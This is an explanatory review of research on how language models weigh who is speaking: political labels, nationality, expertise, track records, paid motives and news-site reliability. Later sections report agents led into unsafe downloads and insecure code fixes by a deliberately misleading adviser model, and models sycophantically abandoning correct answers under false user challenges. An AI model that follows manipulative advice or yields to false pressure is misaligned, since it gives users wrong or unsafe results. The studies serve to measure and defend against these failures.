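| On the left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| In the centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| On the right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

The characters' descriptions did not mention left or right. The model had placed the characters on that scale in a separate conversation, and it didn't see the placements while judging posts. It still connected a character's values with a leader's politics, and this changed the reaction to identical words. On corruption, naming any of the leaders reduced support in every group, including the leader's own side.

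However, the model was predicting how other people would react. A model can predict that a left-wing voter will reject Abascal's posts without giving them less weight itself. The model's knowledge also ended in June 2024, and its picture of the leaders was out of date. Its ranking of the three leaders for right-wing characters matched every monthly survey of right-wing Spaniards up to December 2024, but only 4 of the 20 after that, as those voters warmed to Abascal.

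Party labels can also change what a model takes a statement to mean. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) compares models with human coders at classifying Austrian parties' statements as positive, neutral or negative. Adding the Green Party's name made human coders 22 percentage points more likely to choose "positive", and models 46 points more likely. The models relied on the label about twice as heavily as people did, though using it isn't necessarily a mistake, since knowing who wrote an ambiguous sentence can help a reader interpret it.

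### When the speaker is only a nationality

A person's nationality gives much less information about their views than a politician's name does. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the status of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which included giving no author and attributing the statement to "a person" or to a person from China, France or the United States.

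When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the author was "a person from China". The effect was largest for DeepSeek, whose ratings fell by about 6 points overall. On international politics, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. However, there was no visible effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed with Chinese authors about 1 point more than when no author was named.

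Agreement with single statements could change much more. DeepSeek's agreement with a text in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support Beijing's position. With the same change of author, its agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20%. Grok 2's agreement with a proposal for universal public healthcare fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal didn't match the American system.

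Germani and Spitale think this happens because the models treat individuals as sharing their government's views and rate the statement from that assumed point of view. They doubt that it reflects hostility towards Chinese people. They also suggest that later training may have made the models cautious about official positions. The evidence for the first explanation comes mainly from the reasons the models gave in a few striking cases, and those reasons may not have caused the ratings.

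Whatever the cause, Bayes' rule helps separate reasonable discounting from prejudice. Someone who risks punishment for contradicting their government may praise its press laws regardless of what they think, so the praise is weak evidence. But in DeepSeek's examples, the author contradicted the government by defending press freedom. Like the drug company spokesperson who admits that the drug failed, the author spoke despite having reasons to stay silent, so their word should count for at least as much as a stranger's.

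DeepSeek's ratings, which fell from 95% to 20%, aren't probabilities, and it may have been judging whether the statement suited its author. If they were probabilities, the fall would take the odds from 19 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, a factor of 76. It's hard to see how anything about what Chinese people tend to say could justify a change that large. The text also gave reasons for its opinion, so who wrote it had little bearing on whether it was right. And nationality is a very poor guide to the views of one person in a country of 1.4 billion.

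### Statements that suit their speakers

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models rate a statement as more credible when it suits its speaker. Guan took two profound-sounding but meaningless statements from an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. One ends with "It is in refining that we are guided." Guan attributed each statement to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader and asked models to rate its credibility from 1 to 7.

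Six models answered in two formats, first as themselves and then as 301 of the original participants, whose country and religious beliefs the prompt described. Those participants had rated the physicist higher, at 4.34 against 3.69 for the spiritual leader. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, by between 0.32 and 4.60 points. In the other two, the speakers were level.

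Guan then rewrote the statements with words from physics, and the ending became "It is in quantizing that we are constrained." The statements were still meaningless, but now ten of the twelve combinations favoured the physicist, one was tied and one leaned towards the spiritual leader. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's ratings, which fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the physicist's rose by at most 0.89.

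Guan concludes that the credibility these models assign depends on how well the content fits the speaker's role. They treated a spiritual leader as suited to talking about faith and empathy, but as less credible when talking like a physicist. People, by contrast, seem to have given the scientist some credit even for talk about faith and empathy.

The evidence is narrow, with only two statements in each vocabulary. When models answered as themselves, Guan repeated the same few prompts 301 times. The two largest gaps arose because Qwen and Llama rated the physicist's spiritual statements 1 every time. That rating is defensible, since a physicist who talks nonsense about the cosmos gives a listener some reason for doubt. The scores of 4 to 7 that the same two models gave the spiritual leader for the same empty words are harder to defend. "Credible" is also ambiguous, and the models may have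 rated whether the words sounded like something the speaker would say.

Training could encourage this confusion because it rewards a model for predicting what a speaker is likely to say, even when the speaker's saying it is weak evidence that it is true, as when the estate agent calls the flat quiet. Guan suggests that the habit could come from which words and speakers occur together in pretraining text, or from later training that teaches assistants to treat religion respectfully. Comparing models before and after that later training would help distinguish the two explanations.

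In another of Guan's experiments, models playing real participants matched their initial confidence in their religious and scientific beliefs. But when a trusted expert called the reason behind a religious belief "a mystery", the participants lost 0.61 points of confidence on average, while the models' confidence changed by between −0.25 and +0.09. The characters in Yeste and colleagues' Spanish study may likewise have had realistic opinions but reacted to a speaker differently from the people they resembled.

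### Experts and track records

Expertise is a much better reason than nationality to believe someone. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was right. Each field had four ranks, and the endorsed answer was sometimes wrong. Most of the eleven open models they tested followed endorsements more often as the endorser's rank rose.

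A small version of DeepSeek-R1 shows the pattern well. It answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when they were right | Accuracy when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

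The model did worse when the first-year student was right than when the student was wrong, so it must have tended to avoid the answers the student endorsed. At least four of the other models did the same on these questions. Collins and colleagues' participants similarly seem to have treated an unreliable source as evidence that its claim was false. In an exam question, a beginner's answer may also look like a trap.

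Deferring to a physician is reasonable for a model that gets barely half the questions right, though Mammen and colleagues call the models' deference to high ranks a bias and a vulnerability. With the figures in the table, deferring to this extent raises the model's accuracy as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. If the physician were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from 54% to 85%. The experimenters tested each rank with both right and wrong answers, but a model that saw one prompt at a time had no way to detect this.

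More worryingly, the model was more certain when the physician endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement. Disagreement from an expert should usually make a listener less sure, unless the listener trusts the expert so much that their own view barely counts.

The researchers also recorded the models' internal activity on correct answers written in the style of an expert and in the style of a beginner, with no mention of anyone's job, and took the average difference. When they subtracted this difference while models worked on questions where a physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy moved back towards its level without an endorsement. This suggests that models represent expertise in a similar way whether a title or a writing style indicates it. If so, a writer may gain some of an expert's influence just by imitating an expert's style, which is easy to do.

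Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, does not fully explain why models defer to experts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same false claim sways models far more often when it comes from an apparently credible outside source than when the user states it as a personal belief.

A title is only a rough sign that someone is usually right. In a third experiment, Guan gave the models a track record instead. The prompt described two men in a village, Oren and Teo, who forecast the state of the river each week, and listed twenty weeks of forecasts and outcomes. One man had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. If a forecast seemed 50% likely beforehand, taking the records at face value would make it 90% likely from the better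 forecaster and leave it at 50% from the other, a difference of 40 points. Claude Sonnet and Qwen came close to that difference, while the other four models made less use of the record.

Five of the six models also rated claims about hidden natural causes, such as a summer fever coming from the goat pens, 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster made them. But his record added less than 6 points to claims about spirits, such as a burial ground sending the fever. The spirit claims started near zero, so doubt about the speaker could hardly lower their ratings. When Guan told the models that they lived in a village where everyone knew spirits existed, the gap between the two kinds of claim remained in four of the five models.

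In all six models, the better forecaster also had less influence over natural claims when he credited his forecasts to a river spirit than when he credited them to a measuring post, although the log of his successes was the same. It is reasonable to limit trust to subjects on which someone has been right and to care about how they got their answers. Most of the models in this experiment did both without being told to.

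### Speaking against type

When a speaker says something out of character that they had reasons not to say, a model that weighs evidence should usually rate the statement as more likely to be true, while a model that favors statements typical of the speaker should rate it as less likely.

Yeste and colleagues' results look more like models favoring posts that fit the named leader. Adding a leader's name reduced support by 0.07 to 0.09 when that leader had written the post. When the named leader could not plausibly have written it, support fell by 0.15 in one group of characters and 0.23 in another. But these were different posts, and some of the false attributions made no sense. For example, a post by Feijóo mocking the prime minister for boasting about jobs was attributed to Sánchez, who was the prime minister.

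*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) addresses the question more directly. In its main cases, models rated an argument lower when their written evaluations treated the position as unexpected for the named author. But one model responded as a Bayesian listener might when Christian Lindner, a former leader of Germany's free-market FDP party, appeared as an unexpected supporter of a reform. It took his support as a sign that "the economic constraints are severe enough to overcome ideological preferences". A comparison involving the far-right party AfD was also inconsistent with models penalising every departure from a speaker's political side equally. The paper adds that a statement against interest doesn't always deserve more belief, because the quotation may be made up, the statement may not really harm the speaker, or the speaker may be admitting a weakness in order to persuade.

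These ratings measured agreement with arguments, which is different from belief in facts. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a factual claim changes a model's belief more when it goes against the named speaker's known position.

Such an experiment could use two senators, one who opposes gun control and one who supports it. The experimenter would first check that the model can describe both positions. In some prompts, each senator would announce the same invented finding, that a background-check law in some county had reduced shootings. In others, each would announce that it had not. The model would then estimate the probability that the law had worked. In a separate conversation, it would estimate how likely each senator would be to make the announcement if the law had worked and if it had not. Applying Bayes' rule to those estimates gives the belief the model should have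 reached by its own assumptions.

Suppose the supporter would announce a success with probability 0.95 if the law had worked and 0.70 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.36, so the announcement should raise a listener's belief that the law worked from 50% to 58%. If the opponent would announce a success with probability 0.20 if the law had worked and 0.02 if it had not, the ratio is 10, and belief should rise to 91%. A model that favored statements that fit the speaker's views would instead give more weight to the supporter's announcement.

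The experiment would have to allow for doubt that the quotation is real, which is natural when it sounds out of character. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone invented the opponent's announcement, and that an invented one would report success half the time whether or not the law had worked. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to about 3.4, and belief rises only to 77%. Such doubt weakens the evidence, but makes it evidence against the claim only if people who invent quotations prefer false claims. Suspicion that the quotation was fake would therefore not normally explain a drop in the model's belief below 50% after the opponent's announcement.

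Repeating the test with invented senators, and describing their positions in the prompt, would show whether a model was just favouring politicians it rates highly. Another version could name the senator only in the byline of a longer article and ask about the law without mentioning the senator. The model would then have to consider the speaker without being told to, as Wineburg's historians did and most of his students did not.

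## Models judging a speaker's motives

Listeners often know what a speaker stands to gain, which is more direct information about the speaker than reputation or rank. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take this into account when they read advice and advertising. The study compared the language models' judgments with those of people and with a mathematical model of an ideal listener from psychology.

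### An ideal listener

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) describes this ideal listener. Its model derives the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio from what the speaker wants, whereas they were assumed in the drug-company example.

Suppose someone recommends a credit card. Write a for an action the listener could take, such as getting that card, R_L(a) for what the action is worth to the listener, and R_S(a) for what it is worth to the speaker. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

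R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

The number λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about their own gain, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's. The speaker chooses a statement u by considering what a naive listener would do on hearing it:

P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) ∝ exp[β Σ R_joint(a) π(a | u)]

The sum is over all the actions available to the listener. π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes statements at face value, would choose action a after hearing u. β sets how reliably the speaker picks the statement that serves their aims, and at β = 0 they choose a statement at random. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to make the probabilities of all possible statements add up to 1.

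The ideal listener knows that speakers choose their words like this, and reasons backwards:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) P(R_L) P(R_S) P(λ)

The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about their own reward, the speaker's reward and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's reward or benevolence sums the right-hand side over the possibilities.

Suppose there are two cards, A and B. One is worth 1 to the listener and the other 0, and the listener doesn't know which is which. A naive listener would take whichever card the speaker recommends. Let β be 5, and let λ be 0.2 for a stranger and 0.8 for a close friend. Suppose also that card A pays the speaker a bonus worth 1. When A is the better card, the stranger values A at 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and B at 0, so they recommend A with probability e^5 / (e^5 + e^0) = 0.993. When B is the better card, the stranger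 values A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and still recommends A with probability e^4 / (e^4 + e^1) = 0.953.

| Who recommends card A | Bonus for A | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | None | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Stranger | 1 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Close friend | None | 0.982 | 0.018 | 55 | 98% |
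| Close friend | 1 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 21 | 95% |

The bonus makes the stranger's recommendation almost uninformative but barely affects the friend's. If the stranger passes up the bonus and recommends card B, belief in B rises to 88%, higher than the 73% a stranger with no bonus could produce. The model therefore also accounts for why people should listen to a speaker who goes against self-interest.

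### How closely people match it

Oktar and colleagues first tried the credit-card story on 77 people, with a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending the card for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted the speaker more when the relationship was closer and less when the bonus was larger. With strangers, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so some participants took the recommendation as a sign that the card was bad.

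The same researchers ran two larger experiments for *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In the first, 626 people in the United States rated recommendations for credit cards, houses or medical treatments. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and payment, the average ratings correlated with the rational model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.99 in the three settings. The average correlation for individual participants was 0.60.

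These figures make the model look slightly better than it is. The researchers fitted three of its parameters to the participants' answers, and a much cruder rule explained 31.9% of the variation in ratings, compared with 31.7% for the rational model. The rule subtracts the speaker's payment from their benevolence (λ − R_S) and does not model why the speaker said anything. The rational model did better only at predicting how the effect of a payment shrinks as the speaker gets closer to the listener.

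The second experiment separated the two. Now the speaker's gain went together with the listener's, for instance because the card company split the referral bonus between them. To allow for this, the model adds a number ρ for how closely the two rewards are linked. When ρ is positive, the probability that the action is good for the listener, given a speaker's reward of x, starts at

(1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ x

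With ρ = 0.6 and the largest possible reward, x = 1, the listener starts at 80% instead of 50%, so a big bonus is a reason to trust the advice. The 555 participants also trusted advice more when the speaker earned more from it, which shows that people don't treat every payment as a reason for distrust. The rational model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' average ratings in each setting, while the subtraction rule's correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. The researchers had explained to participants that the rewards were linked and had excluded 83 people who didn't understand this, so the experiment didn't measure how often people notice such links for themselves.

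### Advice and secretly observed answers

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish what a speaker wants them to hear from what they happen to find out. They adapted a guessing game in which two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. The first player sees easy pictures. The second sees harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, and then gets a number from the first player. The number is either advice, which doesn't have to be honest, or the first player's real answer, which the second player has secretly observed.

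GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. As second player, each model moved its guess further towards an answer it had secretly observed than towards advice, as people do. Both models also moved their guesses further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed, and this difference was larger than in people.

The instructions, however, told the second player outright that secretly observed answers were always genuine and that advice might not be. The models could therefore act on this warning without having to infer anyone's motives from a text.

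When asked to reason in writing before answering, the models moved further towards the other player's number, covering more than 60% of the distance in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards secretly observed answers. Wu and colleagues see a risk that written reasoning increases trust in whatever other people say. But GPT-4o's first guess was exactly right less than 20% of the time, compared with 55% for people. A player who is usually wrong should move a long way towards an answer from someone who had an easier picture.

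### Sixteen speakers

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the same three settings as the human participants. In the medical setting, a doctor prescribes a new drug called Zorcidac, whose maker has paid the doctor $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The patient may have found the doctor online or through a recommendation, or the doctor may be the patient's friend or mother.

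Each language model rated three things from 0 to 100: the quality of the drug, house or card when recommended by each of the 16 speakers, how much each speaker cared about the listener, and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put the last two sets of ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings. This tests whether a language model judges a recommendation consistently with its own opinion of the speaker.

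| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large models without extended reasoning came close to both standards. Small models did much worse and, more surprisingly, so did the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of DeepSeek-R1's shortfall came from a change of pronoun. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the prompt described the listener as "you", but −0.14 when a user told the same story about themselves as "I" and asked for the model's opinion.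 The two OpenAI reasoning models also did worse, by about 0.1, when advising a user, which is how most people use these models. Some of the gap may be noise, because Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, against 40 or more for the others.

High correlations in this experiment are easier to achieve than they look. A correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall in the right places, not by how much, so a model whose ratings fell from 52 to 50 as the bonus grew could score as highly as one whose ratings fell from 90 to 10. Each model also rated all 16 speakers in a single conversation, with only the speaker and the payment changing, so the purpose of the question would have been hard to miss. The speaker's gain in these settings was also unconnected to the listener's, so the subtraction rule would probably have fitted the language models' ratings well too.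 The obvious next step would be to give language models the version with shared bonuses, which tested that rule in people.

### Sponsored videos

The third experiment used real advertising instead of short stories. Wu and colleagues took 300 segments from YouTube videos in which the presenter was paid to praise a product. GPT-4o rewrote the transcripts to remove brand names, so that what a model had already learned about a brand would not affect its answers. Three of the large models then rated the product, the value of the deal to the presenter, and how much the presenter cared about viewers, with each rating made in a separate conversation.

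Their product ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the rational model's predictions, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.19 across three language models and four versions of the prompt. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompts that told the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The table averages the correlations over the four prompt versions.

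| Language model | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The improvement was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations. The highest correlation was 0.31, for GPT-4o, which means the rational model accounted for about 10% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings. A sentence about possible bias raised GPT-4o's average correlation to 0.12, while one about the speaker's likely goals raised it only to 0.06.

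The added sentence contained no facts about any channel or product, so if it improved the ratings, the models must already have had relevant knowledge they weren't using. Wineburg's students also sometimes didn't use what they knew. However, Wu and colleagues added the sentence to all three questions, including the two about the presenter, so part of the gain may come from changes in what the models said about presenters rather than in how they judged products.

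### Why the correlation fell

The credit-card story contains little besides who is speaking and how much they earn. To discount the praise in a sponsored segment, a model has to notice that the praise is paid for, estimate what the deal is worth to someone with this kind of channel, and remember this when asked about the product. The transcript also contains features, prices, discount codes and jokes, all of which seem more relevant to whether the product is good. Wu and colleagues suggest that this extra material distracts the models.

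They tested the idea by comparing the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest, using the prompts with the added sentence. The rational model fitted better on the shorter transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.20 against 0.04 on the longer ones. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because six of the 24 correlations are zero to at least fourteen decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce such values, which suggests that the fitted model was predicting the same rating for every video. Also, with about 75 transcripts in each quarter, two correlations have to differ by around 0.33 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only two of the 12 differences were that large, both for GPT-4o.

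Other research also supports the idea that length does harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models performed worse on longer inputs even when the added text contained little or nothing to distract them. But those inputs ran to many thousands of tokens, whereas a sponsored segment usually lasts a minute or two. Length also can't explain most of the fall in correlation. Even the shortest adverts, with the helpful sentence added, gave an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.85 to 0.91 for the same three models on the stories.

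Much of the remaining difference between the stories and the adverts may arise because motives vary less across the adverts and everything else varies more. The stories compared a romantic partner who earned nothing with a stranger who earned $1,000, and kept everything else the same. Every YouTube presenter is a stranger with a paid deal, while the products have little in common. Suppose a rating is the sum of a part that depends on motives and an unrelated part that depends on everything else. If these parts have standard deviations of 20 and 8 points in the stories, ratings will have a correlation of 0.93 with the motive part. If the standard deviations are 2 and 12 in the adverts, the correlation will be 0.16, even though the listener gives motives the same weight in both cases.

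The rational model also leaves out information about the product. A careful listener would rate a well-described password manager above a miracle supplement even if both presenters were equally greedy, and would score worse in the experiment for doing so. Wu and colleagues accept that the language models may have responded to information the formula omits, such as signs of the speaker's competence. They also collected no human ratings of the adverts, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

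A better test would change only the motive. One version of an advert could state that the company paid the presenter $50,000, and another that the presenter bought the product and has no deal with anyone. If distraction is the problem, the difference between the two ratings should shrink as the rest of the transcript gets longer.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a start-up keeps, and asked a model for its own estimate. In some versions, they added a remark about a source's interests. For example, a customer's flattering figure might come with the comment "They came in on the B", meaning that the customer had invested in the start-up. Pradhan and Goley measured the influence of one source, an analyst, on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of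 the other sources and 1 means it matched the analyst's.

The remarks changed the analyst's influence by 0.018 on average across six models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Adding a description of the analyst's methods and statistics changed it by 0.445. The chats were under 500 tokens, so models can make almost no use of hints about motives even in short texts.

The hints were very indirect, though, and some were not about conflicts of interest. In one version of the message, the analyst adds that the same method had predicted an earlier wave of disease before the official figures showed it, which is a reason to trust the method. If the average also covers remarks about the analyst's rivals, which should have increased the analyst's influence, opposite effects may have cancelled out.

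Another result from Pradhan and Goley is consistent with the idea that models fail to use abilities they have. In some chats, the analyst gave an impossibly precise result, a range of 74.97% to 75.03% from only 2,400 accounts. When asked to review the statistics of this claim on its own, models identified the problem at least 95% of the time. In the chats, they questioned the range in their written reasoning only 12% to 29% of the time, and even when they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. The difference is partly due to the instructions, because models asked to review the statistics also criticised every valid claim.

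The four models that could run with or without extended reasoning gave impossible statistics about as much weight as valid ones in both modes. So reasoning doesn't seem to make models credulous, at least about statistics, but it didn't make these models more careful either.

### Advice during a task

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as following links or changing code. People and other programs can advise it as it works, and following bad advice does more damage than giving a poor rating on a scale. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find a safe download, choose an honest listing in an online marketplace and select a fix for insecure code. A second language model, which knew the right answer, sent suggestions meant either to help the agent or to mislead it.

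In every kind of task, good advice generally helped the models and bad advice did considerable harm. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The models often followed bad advice even though they could usually tell a helpful suggestion from a harmful one when the researchers asked them to estimate the value of a suggested action.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents are too trusting. They suggest that training on human approval may be the cause, but they didn't test this. The agents knew only that the adviser was external, so they could discover its motives only by noticing that its suggestions were bad. This makes the study more a test of judging advice by its content than of judging a speaker by what they stand to gain.

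The researchers tried two remedies. One warned that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that asked the model separately what it would do without advice and how good the suggested action was, then combined the answers using a running estimate of how useful the adviser had been. Both reduced the harm from bad advice, the program more than the warning, but they also made the agents benefit less from good advice.

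Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, have a way to tell whether a remedy like this improves a model's judgment or just makes it more stubborn. They had simulated users disagree with seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, its ability to tell them apart is

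d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model that accepts 69% of right challenges and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a warning lowers the two figures to 50% and 16%, d′ is 0 + 1 = 1 again. The model gives in to fewer false claims, but it is no better at recognising them.

Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if they could check the grounds for doing so. The instruction made only one of the seven models better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five models became more likely to give way and four became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

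These results apply to current models to varying degrees. Wu and colleagues' models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and are several generations behind the best ones available in December 2026. Robinson and colleagues used models much closer to the current best (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), so susceptibility to bad advice is not limited to old models. But of the seven models Basta and colleagues tested, only two versions of OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Luna discriminated well, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had handled the sixteen speakers consistently, did not.

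Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents, who could change an account only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that readily gave up correct answers when a user disagreed. The rule specified which evidence to accept, so the models could ignore customers' claims about themselves without judging their motives.

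## Models weighing news outlets, institutions and repeated claims

A chatbot that searches the web rarely has information about what a website's owner stands to gain. Often it has only the site's name and whatever its training text conveyed about the site's record. Researchers have tested whether models use such names, and two of the tests seem to contradict each other. Models gave almost the same weight to reliable and unreliable news sites in a test with real sites, but they consistently favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals in a test with invented sources.

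### Real news sites

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them the answer a named news site had given. Their test, Learn2Discern, used 132 real sites and about 670,000 trials. Some questions tested general knowledge, while others asked for obscure statistics, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

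The researchers rated the sites' reliability with a score that Hause Lin and colleagues had computed from several organisations' largely consistent ratings of news websites. They rated popularity with a score based on links from other websites. They then chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity, so that popular sites in the test were no more likely to be reliable than obscure ones.

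Suppose a model is asked how many countries there are in Africa and first says 50. The true answer is 54. The experimenters multiply the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, and attribute the result to one of the sites. In one trial, the model reads that a respected newspaper said the answer was 27, and is then asked "What do you think now?" If it changes its answer to 40, it has moved by 10. In another trial, a fringe site makes the same claim, and the model might move by only 2.

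A model that behaves in this way shows source discernment, which means that it changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, more than 90% of American chatbot users agreed that chatbots should do so. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured it as

source discernment = ρ(|first answer − second answer|, reliability of the site)

where ρ is the rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if a more reliable site always goes with a larger change, and 0 if there is no relation.

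Across all trials, the correlation was 0.03. It ranged from 0.019 for the small Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and was 0.032 for GPT-5, the newest model tested, which is now more than a year old. The correlation between changes and the sites' popularity was higher but still tiny, at 0.07. Larger and newer models tended to be better at judging the claims themselves, but not at judging who had made them. When GPT-5's first answer was right and the site's claim was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

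The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. If well-known sites are usually better, that might be a fair way to guess about an unfamiliar site, but it could not help in this test.

### Misjudging a site, or ignoring one's own judgement

A model might score badly because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them roughly correctly but doesn't use that judgment when answering. One version of the prompt required the models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer, and to change their answer a lot for a highly reliable source and very little for an unreliable one.

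The models' average rating of each site had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so their ratings were moderately accurate. With this prompt, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the changes had a correlation of 0.089 with the expert scores and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore followed their own ratings much more closely than the experts' scores, but still only loosely, even with instructions on how to do it.

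The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how much the models relied on their view of the site, because they gave the rating after seeing the claim. A number that seemed absurd to a model could have led it both to rate the site lower and to keep its first answer. Collins and colleagues' participants likewise thought less of a source after an unexpected claim. If a site's reliability affected the answers only through the ratings, we would expect the answers to correlate with the expert scores at about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice the actual 0.089. Part of that gap may be noise, since a single rating is less accurate than an average over many trials. It would be better to collect the ratings in a separate conversation, before the model has seen any claim.

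Asking for a rating still helped. As with the YouTube adverts, this suggests the models had some knowledge they weren't using. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to chatbots that search the web. A different prompt, which told models to treat the task as a problem in Bayesian updating, also improved source discernment. But it made them change their answers too readily, and they abandoned more correct answers.

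### Could the wrong numbers hide an effect?

About four-fifths of the claims were wrong by a factor of at least two. A model that correctly answers that spiders have eight legs should not change its answer to sixteen, whichever source makes the claim. The models kept their first answer in 48% of trials, and many of these trials could not have shown an effect of the source, however well the models could assess sources.

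The measure also ranks the changes in answers to all the questions together, although the questions have very different scales. An answer about a country's population can change by millions, while one about a spider's legs can change by only a few. The ranking therefore depends far more on the subject of the question than on the site, so even an ideal listener would score well below 1.

A second measure avoids some of these problems. It compares two trials with the same question and claim but different sites, and checks whether the model moved further for the more reliable site. A model that ignored the site would score 0.5. All 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52.

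This measure counts ties as half, which can also hide an effect. A model often either keeps its answer or adopts the site's number, so two trials with the same claim will often produce the same change. Suppose 80% of the pairs are ties. A score of 0.52 would then mean that the more reliable site won 60% of the remaining pairs, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. That would be a real but modest preference in the cases where the site made a difference.

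The questions are better evidence against a large hidden effect. A little under half of the sampled trials came from opinion surveys and World Bank data, with questions such as how many pupils per teacher Angola had in 1984. Hardly anyone knows the answers, so a figure half or double the true one doesn't look absurd. If models gave much more weight to reliable sites on such questions, the overall correlation should have been higher than 0.03. The wrong numbers probably hide some effect of reliability, but not a large one. They also can't explain why popularity mattered more than reliability, since they would have obscured the effects of both.

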